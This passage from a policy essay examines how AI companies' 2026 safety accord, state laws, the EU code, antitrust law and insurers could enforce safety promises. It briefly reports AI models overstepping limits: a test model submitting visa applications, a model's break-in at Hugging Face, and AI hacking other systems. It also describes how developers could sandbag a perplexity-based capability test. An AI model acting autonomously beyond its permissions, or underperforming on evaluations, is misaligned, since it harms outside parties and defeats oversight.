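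Like Responsible Care's codes, the accord covers procedures. It names no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. It also has no penalty, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that the accord leaves companies to police themselves.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met officials and accepted five. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

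| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
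| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the meeting happens |

Deadlines make adoption easier to check, as the medical editors' deadline did in 2005. But a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep this promise without anyone completing an audit.

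### Who chooses the auditor

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement that the AI companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". A company that hires its auditor also picks and pays the auditor. Under the same arrangement, auditors in Gujarat passed plants that then failed re-checks.

The published terms also do not settle what an auditor may look at. An auditor who sees only written policies can confirm that a control exists. To find out whether it works, the auditor would need incident logs, staff interviews, and access to models that the company uses internally but has not released. This need for access makes an AI audit harder to verify than a pollution audit, because a second auditor can check the first only if the company grants it access too, while anyone with the right instruments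 can measure a factory's smoke again.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might review controls it helped design, or write a favourable report on a narrow assignment, which customers could mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work.

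She runs an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so these rules would bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) is also by an auditor, who has a similar interest in arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. The worry is still reasonable, since underpriced audits were common in Gujarat. But the remedies Desai lists would leave the developer choosing and paying the auditor, and Gujarat's auditors also needed official certification.

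The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and a private standard already exists. The start-up AIUC published AIUC-1, a framework for auditing AI systems, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American firms. Desai reports that the American accountants' professional body now pairs it with SOC 2, its established examination of a company's security controls. The combined service includes technical tests of AI agents, which auditors repeat every quarter. That schedule suits products that change every few months, but the tests examine agents that businesses deploy, so a laboratory could pass them while training a far more dangerous system.

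The six companies could use their meetings to adopt the Gujarat reform's central fund, random assignment of auditors and re-checks. Random assignment would work less well than in Gujarat, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and some of those already work with the companies. Re-checks would still be valuable. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, it was less confident than the company had been.

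### The government behind the accord

In October the administration set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders warned AI companies that slow reporting and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force plans a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Its 120-day clock ends in mid-February 2027, shortly after the accord's last deadline.

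It is unclear what the government would do if a company ignored the warning. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. An executive order in June had created a period for security agencies to review new models early, but the review is voluntary and cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On the day of the accord, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

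This is a weaker position than the one Heritier described in Europe, where firms regulated themselves because they feared a law, since here the president who asked for the promise opposes one. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as keeping a tougher regime possible. Basu also reports that the signatories and the administration understood the accord differently, with Amodei stressing that it was only "a start" and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treating the job as done.

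Some of the companies, unusually, want to be regulated. TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for mandatory national legislation in September. The companies cited competition as their reason for weakening their own promises, and a law would bind their competitors too.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, may already have some power to enforce companies' AI commitments. It can act against companies that deceive customers, and has done so against firms that broke their own published privacy policies. A company that signed a dated commitment, advertised it and then ignored it might face the same kind of case. But Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

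### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer that has trained a very large model and has annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not punish staff who warn of catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which are up to $1 million per violation.

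In Ware's terms, the company makes the rule and the state enforces it, as with a contract, except that no customer or rival bargains over the wording. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside evaluators, but the company decides how strict to be on each. The company can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

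A firm promise therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. Anthropic removed its pause commitment less than eight weeks after the act took effect. There is no evidence that the act caused the change, and Anthropic gave other reasons, but the act gives any company's lawyers a reason to recommend softer wording. It still stops a company from quietly ignoring a promise it leaves in place.

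In the hypothetical example of a six-month pause that costs $6 billion, a $1 million fine is one six-thousandth of the gain from launching. Like the cotton blacklist, a capped fine does not grow with the gain from breaking the rules. A lawsuit by the attorney general would do further damage, though, because it would make internal documents public and might help other plaintiffs.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the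 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unlike the accord, SB 315 would make audits a legal duty, but who chooses the auditors will matter as much in Illinois as in Gujarat.

Neither of these two laws could have been enforced by December 2026, because neither was in force. California's frontier AI act has already come up in court, though in a private case. After the Hugging Face break-in, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI under California's computer-fraud statute. According to Duball, they cite the frontier AI act to argue that OpenAI cannot use the model's autonomy as a defense. If they win, companies would have a reason to control their models whatever their frameworks promised. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

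Drug-trial reporting suggests that even a rarely enforced law can increase disclosure, so a state AI law might lead developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Delaying a valuable model costs much more than posting a table of results, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a law would get developers to pause. The state laws also may not last, and Duball mentions that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules.

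### The European code

The European Union has the strongest powers of any government discussed here. Its AI Act places duties directly on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 offers one way to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

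A signatory writes a safety framework and gives it to the Commission's AI Office. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is within that limit. Outside evaluators must test the model unless the company can show that the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. This resembles the Seoul promise and has the same main weakness, which is that the company sets its own limit.

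However, a regulator now backs the promise. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and, as a last resort, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, that is up to $1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's fixed maximum for one violation.

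Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to judge whether it will. The managers at Peach Bottom responded only after an actual shutdown, and the Commission's power to withdraw a model may likewise matter little until a company believes the Commission would use it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), reports the subscribers' claim that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Subscribers have an interest in this because they get less for their money if competitors agree to improve their products more slowly.

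The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that alleged only that telephone companies had behaved alike, because each might have reached the same decision for its own reasons. Several executives telling reporters that AI is moving too fast looks more like parallel conduct than an agreement. Yet even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because defendants who lose an antitrust case pay three times the damages.

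If AI companies did agree to pause, safety would be a poor defence, because they would be arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 in the leading case, which also concerned a private norm. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that forbade members to compete on price for a job, and the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. Under the rule of reason, judges may consider a restraint's effects on competition, but they may not accept that competition itself is the danger, which is a question for Congress.

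Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because "safety work" covers different activities. Companies can probably share test methods or warn each other about a jailbreak with little legal risk, but an agreement on when to stop training restricts what they sell.

Most specialists seem to think a formal antitrust exemption goes too far. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most who answered opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business group and chose whom to ask, so this is not a survey of the profession. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that existing routes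 offer different degrees of protection.

American law gives competitors several ways to cooperate with less antitrust risk. A group can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. Joint research ventures that register with the government face only single damages, rather than triple, if they lose an antitrust case. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. AI companies can therefore safely ask Congress together to limit the pace of AI, but they could be sued for agreeing among themselves to the same limit. In this respect, antitrust law encourages them to seek legislation rather than a private agreement.

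The White House's involvement does not replace a waiver. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that federal officials' knowledge of the oil companies' scheme did not give the companies immunity. The accord is probably still safe, because it does not call on anyone to sell less or develop more slowly.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

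The limits need a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the words that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

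Suppose a model gave the four words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. Their product is 1/128, so the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. Its average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and any model below it would need extra safeguards.

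This would improve on thresholds such as "severe harm", which the company interprets for itself. It would also treat all signatories alike, so none would need a competitor clause to protect itself from the others.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks. This training can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could use it to keep building more capable models.

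Gaming is a serious problem because a company near the limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could leave the kind of text the test uses out of training, or submit for testing a version made to predict badly. An outside tester with full access to the model could make cheating harder and could supplement the single number with tests of practical ability.

Kaplan's publication of Anthropic's figures may still be the most promising part of the exchange. Rivals who publish one measurement at a time can build trust in small steps, as Schelling's two donors did, and publishing a figure is less risky under antitrust law than agreeing on a limit. An agreed limit would give the subscribers evidence of an actual agreement, which their September complaint may have lacked.

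### Suppliers, insurers and customers as gatekeepers

The most obvious gatekeepers for AI companies are the few suppliers of chips and computing power. Nvidia, the leading chip maker, signed the accord, but as a company promising to control its own models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also build models, so as gatekeepers they would be judging their competitors.

Browser makers lose little by dropping a small certificate authority from their trust lists, but a cloud company that turned away a leading AI laboratory would lose one of its largest customers, probably to a rival cloud. If cloud companies agreed to refuse together, they would invite the kind of antitrust case that forced the film studios to give up their theatres. A supplier acting alone is usually free to choose its customers, but the laboratory can then go elsewhere.

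Apple and Google could remove an AI company's app from their stores. But they review what the app does on a customer's phone and see little of what the company trains or uses internally. AI companies also sell through websites and directly to businesses, and neither requires the app.

Insurers look more promising in principle. *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* (Prickett, 2026) reports that insurers expect claims of many millions of dollars if people sue developers over AI wrongdoing, and that recent cases of AI hacking other organisations' systems have added to the concern. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to demand an honest audit, unlike a developer buying its own. The nuclear utilities' insurer used the inspectors' ratings this way, but the law requires reactor owners to carry insurance, while a large AI company can go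 without it. Insurers could also exclude AI from their policies, which would leave the company uninsured and no safer.

Large customers can refuse to deal with an AI company more easily than its suppliers can, because several companies sell comparable models. A bank could require a finished audit before it buys, which would enforce the accord's third layer in a way that the White House has not. But customers won't necessarily use this power to promote safety. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep its models out of defence work, after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The limits came from Anthropic's rules for users, not its safety framework, but one of the world's largest buyers had still tried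 to penalise a company for keeping restrictions it had written for itself.
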